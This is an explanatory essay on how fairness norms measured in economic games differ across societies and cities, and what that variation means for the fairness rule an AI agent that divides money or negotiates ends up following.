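# Whose fairness norms should an AI system follow? Cultural variation in fairness and the choice of a target for alignment

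## What a fairness norm is and how games measure it

A fairness norm is a group's shared rule for dividing benefits and burdens or for responding to unfair conduct. Economists and anthropologists study such norms by having people play short games for real money, and the results differ between societies. These differences matter for artificial intelligence because software that divides money, negotiates or gives advice has to act on some rule about fair shares, and its users do not all hold the same one.

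Take an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for people with little supervision, which has to pay out 900 dollars for a translation job. Two people in different countries did the work, and one of them put in twice as many hours as the other. The first expects 600 dollars, because pay should follow hours. The second expects 450, because partners split equally. Each would hold to the same rule if the hours were reversed. The agent cannot leave the amount blank, and whatever figure it enters follows one partner's norm, or the other's, or some third rule that came from its developers or its training data. Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with the values it ought to serve, and here there are two sets of values and one payment. (Statistical fairness criteria for classifiers, which compare a program's errors across groups of people, are a different matter.)

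*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most members of a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what most members think one ought to do. The two can conflict. In the case of littering, the paper's subject, nearly everyone may disapprove of dropping paper in a car park that is covered with it. Similarly, the members of a group may believe in equal shares of money and still keep most of it when nobody can object. A program that copies what they do will then divide money differently from a program that copies what they approve of.

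According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, philosophers tend to represent norms as equilibria of games, sustained by self-fulfilling expectations. Each person follows the rule partly because everyone else expects it. Games suit the study of norms partly because the experimenter fixes the payoffs and keeps the players anonymous, so whatever the players expect of each other must come from outside the game.

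### Four games

The benchmark for every game below is a player who cares only about their own income and assumes that everyone else does too. The student figures come from *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005), which summarises earlier laboratory work and then reports how people in fifteen small-scale societies played three of the games.

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter pairs two strangers and provisionally gives one of them, the proposer, a sum of money, say 100 dollars. The proposer offers part of it to the other player, the responder, who knows the total. If the responder accepts an offer of 20 dollars, she gets 20 and the proposer keeps 80. If she rejects it, both get nothing. The game ends after her decision. An income-maximising responder accepts any positive amount, and an income-maximising proposer who foresees this offers the smallest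 amount possible.

When students play the ultimatum game, the most common offer is almost always 50%, the mean offer is between 40% and 45%, and responders reject offers of 20% about half the time. A student who rejects 20 dollars out of 100 gives up that money to deprive the proposer of 80. Henrich and colleagues report that the basic results hold even when the sum is worth three months' income, and that some American responders still rejected offers of around 20% when the sum was 400 dollars.

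The rejections also make generosity profitable. A proposer who offers 20% and is rejected half the time earns 40% of the sum on average, while one who offers an equal split that nobody rejects earns 50%. A fair offer alone therefore does not show whether the proposer was motivated by a belief in fairness or by a sensible fear of losing everything.

The dictator game has the same rules as the ultimatum game, except that the second player cannot reject the offer, so the first player has no rejection to fear. A first player who wanted only to maximise income would give nothing. Among students, the most common gift is typically also nothing, but the mean is usually between 20% and 30% of the money and varies more from study to study than in the ultimatum game. Very roughly, the average gift is a little over half the average ultimatum offer.

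A public goods game sets each player's interest against the group's. Suppose four players have 20 dollars each and choose, simultaneously and anonymously, how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot by half and divides it equally among all four, regardless of what each put in. If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 80 to 120 dollars and each player leaves with 30. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three give everything, that player leaves with 42.50 and the others with 22.50 each. A player who wants only to maximise their own income will contribute nothing, because each dollar they put in returns 37.5 cents to them.

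In a single round, students contribute 40% to 60% on average, but most give either everything or nothing. When the same partners play repeatedly, contributions fall towards zero. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, gathered the final rounds of many such experiments and found that 73% of subjects gave nothing. They compared this with an experiment by Fehr and Gächter in which players could see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce their earnings. Roughly 80% of those players contributed their full endowment in the last round, though the same subjects had mostly defected when punishment was unavailable. Anyone inferring this group's norm from its behaviour therefore has to choose which of the two games to use.

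The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker. In a common version, the dictator has 100 points, the recipient has none and the onlooker has 50. The dictator may pass up to 50 points to the recipient. The onlooker sees the transfer and may then spend points to reduce the dictator's earnings by three points for each point spent. If the dictator passes nothing and the onlooker spends 10, the three players end with 70, 0 and 40. An income-maximising onlooker spends nothing, and a dictator who knows this passes nothing. Because the dictator has taken nothing from the onlooker, spending points to punish looks like better evidence of an injunctive norm than an angry responder's refusal does. The evidence is still imperfect, because the onlooker has fewer points than a stingy dictator.

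### Inequity aversion as a formula

Fehr and Schmidt asked whether one simple principle could account for fair offers in bargaining, free-riding in public goods games and the return of cooperation under punishment. They assumed that alongside purely selfish people there are some who dislike unequal outcomes, and who dislike them more when they are on the losing side. For two players, the utility of one of them (the quantity that player tries to make as large as possible) is

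U = own payoff − α × (shortfall) − β × (advantage)

The shortfall is how much more the other player has, or zero if the other has less. The advantage is how much less the other player has, or zero if the other has more. Fehr and Schmidt require that β be no larger than α and that 0 ≤ β < 1. With more than two players, each player averages these comparisons over all the others. A selfish person has α = β = 0. Someone with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. Someone with α = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a richer partner's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

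From this the smallest acceptable ultimatum offer follows in a few lines. Set the whole sum to 1 and let the proposer offer a share s below one half. If the responder accepts, she has s and the proposer has 1 − s, so her shortfall is 1 − 2s and her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If she rejects, both have nothing, there is no inequality, and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts when

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, when s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

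With α = 1 the threshold is one third. At that offer she gets 1/3, the proposer has 1/3 more than she does, and the two terms cancel. The threshold rises with α but never reaches one half, however much she hates being behind. If β is below 1, she always accepts an offer above one half, because the money she would lose by rejecting it outweighs her dislike of being ahead.

Fehr and Schmidt then assigned values of α to a population to match the pattern of offers and rejections in ultimatum experiments.

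| α | Smallest acceptable offer | Assumed share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any positive amount | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 30% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 30% |
| 4 | 4/9 | 10% |

They chose these shares by judgment rather than statistical estimation. The same numbers, together with a similar set for β, also help explain behavior in other games. They imply that randomly formed groups will almost never sustain contributions to a public good without punishment, and that about 61% of four-person groups meet the conditions for full contribution when punishment is possible. These numbers also fit markets in which many sellers compete for one buyer and the buyer gets all the gains, since no single seller can make the outcome equal by holding out.

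The formula fits the dictator game less well. A dictator who gives one more dollar loses that dollar and reduces their advantage over the recipient by two, so the gift is worth making only if β is greater than 0.5. The formula therefore predicts a gift of either half or nothing, except when β is exactly 0.5, but many real dictators give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt concede that some people's dislike of being ahead does not seem to be linear.

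Fehr and Schmidt's model also gives an odd account of the onlooker in the third-party game. If the dictator passes nothing, each point the onlooker spends closes the gap with the dictator by two and the gap with the recipient by one. Averaged over the two comparisons, that is worth α + β/2 to the onlooker, who punishes whenever this exceeds the 1 point spent. How the dictator treated the recipient does not enter the calculation, because the model's players are self-centred, meaning that each compares their own payoff with everyone else's and is indifferent to inequality between two other people.

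### From a fitted parameter to a machine's objective

A program that plans, or that learns by trial and error, needs some quantity to maximise, and U can serve as that quantity. Suppose a developer builds an agent that bargains on behalf of its user and sets α = 1 because that value fits many experimental subjects. When the sum to be divided is 90 dollars, the agent rejects every offer below 30. It rejects an offer of 20, for example, because accepting gives a utility of 20 − (70 − 20) = −30 and rejecting gives 0. The agent has maximised U, but a user who would gladly have taken the 20 dollars gets nothing.

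The experimental subjects still influence an agent whose α is set to zero. If it makes offers, it has to forecast which ones the other side will accept, and the obvious forecast is a distribution like the one in the table. 90% of responders would accept an offer of one third, which leaves the proposer two thirds of the sum, for an average of 60%. Only 60% would accept one quarter, for an average of 45%. All of them would accept four ninths, but the proposer would then keep only about 56%. So an agent with no concern for fairness offers a third, which agrees with Fehr and Schmidt's remark that even a completely selfish proposer should never offer less. If the same agent had accurate data about a population that accepts almost any offer, it would offer close to zero.

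The agent holding the translators' 900 dollars has no payoff of its own to compare with theirs, so it can't use a self-centred utility function. The developer might instead have it maximise the sum of the two partners' utilities. Since the total is fixed, that sum equals 900 minus the gap between the two payments multiplied by the sum of the lower-paid partner's α and the higher-paid partner's β. If either number is above zero, the best gap is zero, and the agent pays each partner 450 dollars. No measured values of α and β would make the formula favour the partner who believes that pay should follow hours, because it treats every difference in money as a departure from fairness.

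Fehr and Schmidt had a good reason to use equality as the reference point in the laboratory. Their subjects come in as equals, know nothing about one another and are assigned roles at random. Outside the laboratory, they write, the relevant reference group and reference outcome are "ultimately an empirical question". If two people worked different hours on the same job, for example, a developer could measure the gap from a 600/300 split instead of an equal one. The same mathematics would then recommend 600/300, so the choice of reference point affects the recommendation more in this case than the choice of α.

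### Who the players were

Henrich and colleagues stress that virtually all the subjects in the studies behind the benchmarks were university students. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) reviews comparative findings across the behavioural sciences to examine how much that matters. It popularised the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the societies from which most research participants have come.

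Most of their sampling figures come from Arnett's analysis of the top journals in six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. In those journals, 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. A randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West. The reviewers considered the subject pool in experimental economics, the source of the four games, not much more diverse.

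Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argue that generalising from a narrow sample would be reasonable if there were good evidence that populations vary little in the matter at hand, or if the sample came from near the middle of the human range. They find that neither condition holds for fairness. In a comparison of fifteen societies, non-student adults from the United States made the highest average dictator offers, nearly double those of the Hadza, who are foragers in Tanzania, and the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon. The Americans' ultimatum offers were the second highest. They also tied for first place on a measure of punishment, the offer that would earn a proposer the most given how often responders reject. In about half of the small-scale societies, some responders rejected offers above 50%, which Fehr and Schmidt's model cannot produce with any values of α and β it allows.

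Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan take no general position on the origins of population differences, and they expect humans everywhere to share much of their psychology. They suggest that economists using these games may have been measuring norms for dealing with money and strangers, which developed alongside markets and large settled populations. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, reply that players in different places may simply interpret the situation differently. To show how much the starting sample matters, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan imagine a science whose entire database came from Tsimane villages. Its researchers would worry about generalising from that sample, yet on these measures the Tsimane are about as typical of humanity as Americans, who are at the opposite end of the range.

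American students also differ from other American adults. In the dictator game, adults in Missouri gave 47% on average and university freshmen gave 32%. Ultimatum offers rise between the first and last years of university, and behaviour in the games does not settle at its adult level until about age 24. Across measures of trust, fairness, cooperation and punishment, undergraduates consistently score lowest among the adults of their own country. A developer who tunes an agent's generosity to student data would therefore set it too low for other adults in the students' country but, based on the dictator game results, still too high for the Hadza.

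## How bargaining and punishment differ across societies

Early comparisons of bargaining between countries relied on students. In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991), people in each city played two games: a market with several traders and a two-person bargaining game. Market outcomes reached the theoretical equilibrium in all four cities. Bargaining outcomes departed from the theory in every city and also differed between countries, and bargainers frequently failed to agree.

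The differences were modest. *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (Henrich, 2000) compares first-round ultimatum game results from three of these cities with later results. Students offered an average of 45% in Pittsburgh and Tokyo and 36% in Jerusalem, and the most common offer in all three cities was half. In Yogyakarta, Indonesia, students offered an average of 44% whether the sum was $10 to $15 or $80 to $120. Many economists took this regularity as a sign that humans have an innate sense of fairness, an innate taste for punishing, or both, and built their models on that assumption.

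Henrich collected his own data among the Machiguenga, who hunt, fish, gather and grow manioc in the Peruvian Amazon. Each family produces nearly everything it needs and rarely cooperates with other families. In Henrich's ultimatum game, each pair of players had 20 soles to divide, about 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hire locally. He explained the game in Spanish, a schoolteacher explained it again in Machiguenga, and each player had to answer practice questions before playing. Henrich turned away several people who still could not answer them after half an hour or more.

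The 21 Machiguenga proposers offered 26% on average, and their most common offer was 15%. Responders accepted nine of the ten offers below 20%.

To check whether his procedure had produced the Machiguenga results, Henrich repeated the experiment with anthropology graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles. He kept the same instructions, practice questions and experimenter, and raised the stake to 160 dollars so that it again equaled about 2.3 days' pay. He told the students that their partner belonged to their department, which, like the Machiguenga village, had about 70 adults. The 15 student proposers offered 48% on average, and none offered less than 20%. Henrich could not control for how each group saw him, but if people offer more to look good in front of a wealthy visitor, this should have raised the Machiguenga offers more than the students' offers.

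The interviews after the games are at least as informative as the averages. Several Machiguenga responders told Henrich that they would accept any amount. They seemed to regard being the responder as bad luck and did not resent the proposer. Students in Los Angeles usually said they would reject anything under about 25%. Some who offered half had considered offering less but decided against it because the responder might refuse. The few Machiguenga who offered half called it fair and said their neighbours would certainly have accepted less. All of them had had more contact with Westerners, especially missionaries, than other Machiguenga had. An offer of 50% could therefore reflect caution in Los Angeles and a belief about fairness, possibly an imported one, in the Amazon.

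### Fifteen small-scale societies

The result from 21 pairs in one village could have been a fluke, so a group of anthropologists and economists met in 1997 to plan a larger test. Twelve field researchers ran experiments in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries: three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn gardeners, four of nomadic herders and two of settled small farmers. Henrich and colleagues report that players never learned who their partner was, each game lasted a single round, and the stake was worth at least a day's local wages. The researchers ran the ultimatum game in all fifteen societies, with 564 pairs in total, and public goods or dictator games in some.

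The table gives the results for eight of the fifteen societies. Henrich and colleagues report mean offers ranging from 26% to 58% in their text, but from 25% to 57% in their table. The figures below follow their table.

| Society | Country and livelihood | Pairs | Mean offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Indonesia, whale hunting | 19 | 57% | 4 of 20 (sham) | 3 of 8 (sham) |
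| Aché | Paraguay, gardening and foraging | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia, gardening | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza | Tanzania, foraging | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga | Peru, gardening | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
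| Quichua | Ecuador, gardening | 15 | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The Lamalera rejections were responses to invented offers. Alvard, the researcher there, expected his responders to receive few low offers, so he showed them 20 invented ones that averaged 30%. He also used packs of cigarettes instead of money to avoid the appearance of gambling.

How much people offer and how readily they reject offers do not always go together, so societies cannot be ranked on a single scale from selfish to fair. Aché proposers offered close to half although no responder rejected anything, so they had little apparent reason to fear rejection. Hadza proposers often made low offers, even though responders rejected more than four in ten of them. Among the Tsimane and the Quichua, offers were low and every responder accepted. A developer who knew only a society's average offer therefore could not predict how its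 members would respond to an offer.

Several cells in the last column contain too few offers to support any conclusion. The Aché made only two offers of 20% or less, and the Au made only one, which is not enough to conclude that the Au reject low offers. The contrast between the Hadza (9 of 21) and the Machiguenga (1 of 10) rests on more decisions than most, but still on only 31 people.

### Refusing more than half

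In most places, responders are more likely to accept larger offers. Among the Au and the Gnau, however, many proposers offered more than half of the money, and responders rejected these offers nearly as often as offers below half.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in gift-giving, through which people in Au and Gnau villages, and across Melanesia, compete for status. Anyone who accepts a gift, even one they did not ask for, is strongly obliged to repay it. Until they do, they rank below the giver, who may demand repayment at an awkward moment or in an unwelcome form, such as support in a political alliance. People therefore often refuse very large gifts. Someone who grew up with this custom might feel the same unease when a stranger offers 60% of a sum of money, even though the game is anonymous and nobody can collect the debt.

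Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that they arrived at this interpretation after the event. They also suspect that the refusals may be less unusual than the offers. Many societies disdain excessive generosity, so the Au and Gnau may differ mainly in that their proposers make such offers at all. Either way, for a program that negotiates, raising an offer to be safe is sensible with students in Pittsburgh but may lower the chance of a deal with Au responders.

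### What a low offer earns

Whether a low offer earns the proposer more than an even split depends on who receives it. A proposer who offers 20% keeps 80% if the responder accepts, so the offer earns more on average when responders accept it more than 62.5% of the time. With students, it earns about 0.40 of the sum on average, compared with 0.50 for an even split. Machiguenga responders accepted nine in ten low offers, and at that rate a 20% offer earns about 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Hadza responders accepted 12 of 21 low offers, which gives about 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.46.

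The Machiguenga figure is based on ten decisions, one of which was a rejection, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rejection rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. At 45%, the low offer would earn the proposer 0.44 of the stake on average, and an even split would earn more. The best guess is still that low offers paid well in the village, but the data don't rule out that even splits paid better.

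Henrich and colleagues estimated the offer that would have earned a proposer the most in each group where rejections became less common as offers rose. The average offer was higher than this estimate in all of these groups. In about half of them the gap was too large to attribute to chance, while Hadza proposers and Sangu farmers in Tanzania came close to maximising their income.

Ordinary risk aversion does not explain the excess. It could account for the offers of the Shona in Zimbabwe only if a proposer valued a 50 percent chance of winning nine dollars at about four cents, and the other groups with an excess to explain would require even more extreme risk aversion. Henrich and colleagues also measured attitudes to risk directly among the Sangu and among Mapuche farmers in Chile, and both groups preferred gambles to safe amounts.

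Pessimism about the other player explains the offers better. In six groups, the average offer was only slightly above the highest offer that still risked refusal on the most pessimistic reading of the data. Among the Machiguenga, for instance, the average was 26% and the highest risky offer was 25%. Proposers behaved as if any offer that might be refused certainly would be, and offered slightly more. Some of the apparent generosity in these figures may therefore be caution, as it was for some of the students in Los Angeles.

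Caution cannot explain gifts in the dictator game, because the recipient cannot reject them. The researchers ran the game in three societies. The average gift was 32% of the money among the Tsimane, 31% among the Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, and 20% among the Hadza. Each figure is lower than the same group's average ultimatum offer, by a seventh for the Tsimane and two-fifths for the Hadza. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, a short early report on the project by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, lists the most common gift as half the money among the Orma, a quarter among the Tsimane and a tenth among the Hadza. Students most often give nothing. Giving nothing was also common among the Hadza, but no Tsimane player did so.

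Behaviour across the three games departed from income maximisation in all fifteen societies, but in different ways. The smallest possible offer was not common in any society. Responders, however, did behave like income maximisers in about half of the societies, which students do not. An even split was the most common ultimatum offer in many groups but not all, and the most common offer went as low as 15%. The fifteen societies therefore share little beyond the fact that people in all of them gave away money that a selfish player would have kept. How much they gave, and whether anybody would pay to punish a low offer, varied between societies.

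Results from industrial countries vary less, and responders there seem to differ more than proposers. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders' behaviour differed between regions of the world but proposers' did not, so comparing average offers alone would not have revealed the difference.

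### The shape of contributions

The average can be even less informative in public goods games. The same experimenters gave identical instructions to Machiguenga villagers and University of Michigan students. Each group of four started with a common pot, each player could withdraw a limited amount, and the experimenters increased whatever remained by half and divided it equally. On average, students left 43% of what they could have taken, and the Machiguenga left 22%. A third of the students and 38% of the Machiguenga took everything they could. About a quarter of the students took nothing, while none of the Machiguenga did.

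Aché players contributed 65% on average, but this figure is not directly comparable with the other two because they played in groups of five, contributed their own money, and the pot was doubled. Students also contribute more when the multiplier is higher. Fewer than 2% of Aché players gave nothing, about 3% gave everything, and the rest gave an amount in between.

Tsimane players contributed 54% on average, within the 40% to 60% range that is normal for students. But students mostly give either everything or nothing, while almost every Tsimane player gave a middling share, so the similar averages do not show that Tsimane villagers and American students have the same norm. A program that learned from the average would predict Tsimane players quite well, but for students it would predict a contribution that few of them make.

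### Differences between neighbours

Some of the widest gaps were between people who live side by side. In the Ecuadorian settlement of Conambo, the Achuar and the Quichua meet often and intermarry, yet Achuar proposers offered 43% on average and Quichua proposers 25%. Patton paired players from the two groups at random, so both sets of proposers faced the same mix of responders and the same chance of rejection for a given offer. The estimate is rough because there were only 14 Achuar and 15 Quichua proposers, but the gap of 18 percentage points is over half the difference between the lowest and highest averages in the project.

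In Chile, too, neighbouring groups played differently. Mapuche farmers and their non-Mapuche neighbours in town have lived together and intermarried for over a century, yet in the same public goods game the Mapuche contributed about a third of their money and the townspeople 58%. Hadza foragers in the largest camp offered 40% in the ultimatum game and those in the smaller camps 27%, although people move freely between camps. But distance and language sometimes made no difference. The Au and the Gnau cannot understand each other's languages, yet they played in the same unusual way. The Torguud and the Kazakhs, two herding peoples in Mongolia with very different histories, made average offers within a percentage point of each other.

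A country is therefore often the wrong unit for describing fairness norms. An agent with a single setting for "Ecuador" would average the norms of the Achuar and the Quichua, and the result would fit neither group. Using smaller units only partly solves the problem, because group membership accounted for about 12% of the variance in individual offers, and most of the variation was between members of the same group.

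### Punishing the generous

In all of these games, people met only once. Groups that interact repeatedly can settle into cooperation or lose it, and the chance to punish affects which happens. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, studied this with 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities. They deliberately chose students, who were of similar age, mostly middle class and usually strangers to each other, so that differences in education or wealth were less likely to explain differences between cities.

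Players sat at computers in anonymous groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so if all four gave everything, each earned 32 tokens. The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, always with the same partners. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then assign deduction points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three, and nobody learned who had punished them.

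Suppose three players contribute 20 tokens each and the fourth contributes 5. The project pays each player 26, so the three end with 26 and the fourth, who kept 15, has 41. If one of the three spends 3 tokens to punish the fourth, the punisher ends with 23 and the fourth with 32. In the usual account, this kind of punishment sustains cooperation. But the fourth player can also spend 3 tokens to take 9 from one of the three. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, which they define as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. A dislike of inequality does not explain it here, because the fourth player was the richest in the group before any punishment.

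Antisocial punishment occurred in all sixteen cities, but the amount varied widely. The table lists the cities from most to least antisocial punishment, with each city's average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
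| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. When students could punish each other, Boston's average contribution nearly doubled, while Muscat's did not change. Melbourne's average rose from the lowest of any city to more than 14 tokens. Across the cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions in the punishment rounds was −0.90.

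Punishment of free riders, people who contributed less than the punisher, varied only weakly from city to city. Punishment of generous players varied much more. In some cities students punished them as harshly as free riders, while in others they barely punished them at all. Both groups include Western and non-Western cities. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* groups Athens with Muscat, Istanbul and Minsk as places where a substantial share of students paid to penalise people more generous than themselves, and Chengdu with Boston, Melbourne and Zurich as places where students quickly took the chance to gain together.

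Earlier comparable experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found that punishment raises contributions. Herrmann and colleagues found an at least weakly significant increase in eleven cities and no significant change in the other five. An AI system that advises an online community on its rules could recommend, based on the evidence from Boston, that members be able to fine one another. In Muscat or Athens, the same advice would have cost members money in fines without increasing cooperation.

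Showing that antisocial punishment causes low contributions is harder. Cities that contributed little in the first round, before anyone had experienced punishment, went on to punish generous players more, so both behaviors could come from something the students brought to the experiment. Herrmann and colleagues also compared individual groups, adjusting for each group's initial contributions. Each additional point of antisocial punishment was associated with contributions about 2.2 tokens lower in later rounds, or about 1.3 tokens lower when they compared groups within the same city. The weaker link within cities is consistent with a causal effect but does not prove one.

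Revenge is probably the main motive for antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was one of the high contributors. In seven cities, students who had lost more to punishment in one round clearly spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, and most of the other cities showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. Some antisocial punishment may be meant to raise contributions. The definition includes punishing people who contributed equally, so it covers a player who gave 5 tokens and punishes another who gave 5 in the hope that both will give more. Herrmann and colleagues also mention a taste for dominance, resentment of people who make others look bad, and hostility to anyone who departs from what the group does.

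Herrmann and colleagues then compared students' punishment of other players with two measures of their societies. One came from the World Values Survey, in which residents of each country rated how justifiable they found tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The other was an index of the rule of law, based on factors such as the quality of the police and courts. In countries where residents condemned free riding more strongly, students punished free riders harder and generous players less. Where the rule of law was stronger, students also punished generous players less, but their punishment of free riders did not clearly differ.

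The survey answers are closer to an injunctive norm, a shared view of how people should behave, than the students' behaviour in the game is. On the survey's scale, 10 means that free riding is never justified, and the sixteen country scores range from 6.91 to 9.79. The average resident therefore leaned towards condemning free riding in every country, including those where students paid to punish players who did not free ride.

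## Which inequalities people in sixty countries accept

Every player in the games above had their own money at stake, so their choices mixed views about fairness with other motives. A proposer who offers half may fear a refusal, and a student who fines a generous partner may want revenge. A spectator divides money between two other people and keeps none of it. Nobody can refuse the division, and neither recipient has done anything to the spectator. The spectator's choice therefore mostly reflects an opinion about what the two people should get, although the spectator may also care about the total amount of money.

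*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with Norwegian 15-year-olds. In one task, two teenagers had each earned 50 kroner, about five dollars, and each proposed a division of the total. On average, they gave the other person clearly less than half, though closer to half than to nothing. In another task, the same teenagers decided, as spectators, whether to equalise the earnings of two other people, one of whom had earned three times as much as the other. Teenagers from families in the bottom fifth for both income and education equalised more often than the rest. The two groups were equally selfish with their own money, so the first task alone would not have revealed the difference in their fairness views.

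The second task also differs from a standard dictator game because the recipients had worked for the money. Most views of fairness recommend an equal split of money that nobody has earned, but they disagree about earned money. Suppose that two people together earn X, that the first produces a₁ units and the second a₂, and that prices p₁ and p₂, which neither controls, determine what each unit earns. Almås and colleagues define the first person's fair share under three views:

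- Egalitarian: X/2
- Meritocratic: X × a₁/(a₁ + a₂)
- Libertarian: X × a₁p₁/(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂)

An egalitarian rejects inequality from both luck and performance, a meritocrat accepts it only from performance, and a libertarian accepts it from both as long as the procedure was fair. Say the two translators have 900 dollars to share. The first worked 20 hours and the second 10, but the client happened to pay four times as much per hour for the second translator's language, so the first translator's work brought in 300 dollars and the second's 600. An egalitarian would pay each of them 450. A meritocrat would divide the money by hours worked, giving the first translator 600, while a libertarian would pay each translator what their work brought in.

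### Two workers and six dollars

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) used spectators to measure these views among more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which contain about 80% of the world's population. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026. An early presentation with the same title (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. The polling company Gallup gave the task to representative samples in its 2018 world poll, with at least 1,000 people in each country, over 3,600 in China and 3,000 in India.

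The researchers hired workers for a small job through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and used the same pool of workers for every country. They paired the workers and provisionally assigned six dollars to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. Each spectator decided the final payments for one real pair. A computer assigned spectators at random to one of three conditions.

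| Condition | Why one worker had the six dollars | Divisions the spectator could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Won a lottery | 6/0, 4.50/1.50 or 3/3 |
| Performance | Was the more productive of the two | 6/0, 4.50/1.50 or 3/3 |
| Costly redistribution | Won a lottery | 6/0, 3.60/1.20 or 2/2 |

In the third condition, half of any money the spectator took from the first worker disappeared, so an equal split left the two workers with four dollars between them instead of six. The spectators knew this and knew why one worker had the money. The researchers adjusted the sums for purchasing power in each country.

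Almås and colleagues measure the inequality a spectator chose by dividing the difference between the two payments by their sum. A division of 6/0 scores 1, 4.50/1.50 scores 0.5 and 3/3 scores 0. They treat this measure as equivalent, for two people, to the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality in a country. The options in the costly condition also score 1, 0.5 and 0, so the averages are comparable across all three conditions.

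### Inferring the three views

Each spectator made one decision, which is not enough to classify that person. Someone who splits the money equally after a lottery could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat. Someone who leaves 6/0 after a performance contest could be a meritocrat or a libertarian. But random assignment makes the groups in the different conditions alike on average, so Almås and colleagues can estimate how common each view is in a country by comparing them:

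- The libertarian share is the share of spectators who accept inequality in the luck condition.
- The egalitarian share is the share who split equally in the performance condition.
- The meritocratic share is the share who accept inequality in the performance condition minus the share who accept it in the luck condition.

Suppose 30% of spectators in a country accept inequality after a lottery and 75% accept it after a performance contest. The estimate is then 30% libertarians, 45% meritocrats and 25% egalitarians.

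The subtraction works only if everyone who accepts inequality from luck would also accept it from performance. Some people might accept it only from luck, perhaps because they think a lottery gives everyone an equal chance and a contest does not. If 5% of the population held this view, the method would count them as libertarians in the first condition and as egalitarians in the second, and its estimate of the meritocratic share would be five points too low.

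The short menu also makes some spectators hard to classify. A spectator who chooses 4.50/1.50 after a lottery does not exactly fit any of the three views. In the performance condition, some meritocrats may be counted as egalitarians. Suppose a spectator believes that pay should be proportional to output and guesses that the losing worker produced 40% of the total. That worker's fair payment would be 2.40 dollars, but the closest option is 3/3, which counts as egalitarian. The estimated shares are therefore best read as shares of people who behave like each type in this task.

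### Norway, China and the countries between them

Country averages varied much more after a lottery (very roughly from 0.2 to 0.8) than after a performance contest (roughly from 0.6 to 0.9). The table shows where ten countries ranked in the 2020 presentation. In the first three columns, the rankings run from 1, where spectators left the least inequality, to 60, where they left the most. In the last column, 1 is the country where the inequality spectators left depended least on whether performance or luck had decided who got the money.

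| Country | Luck | Performance | Costly redistribution | Effect of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 1 | 57 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 6 | 60 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 5 | 54 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 26 | 50 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 34 | 28 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 29 | 3 |
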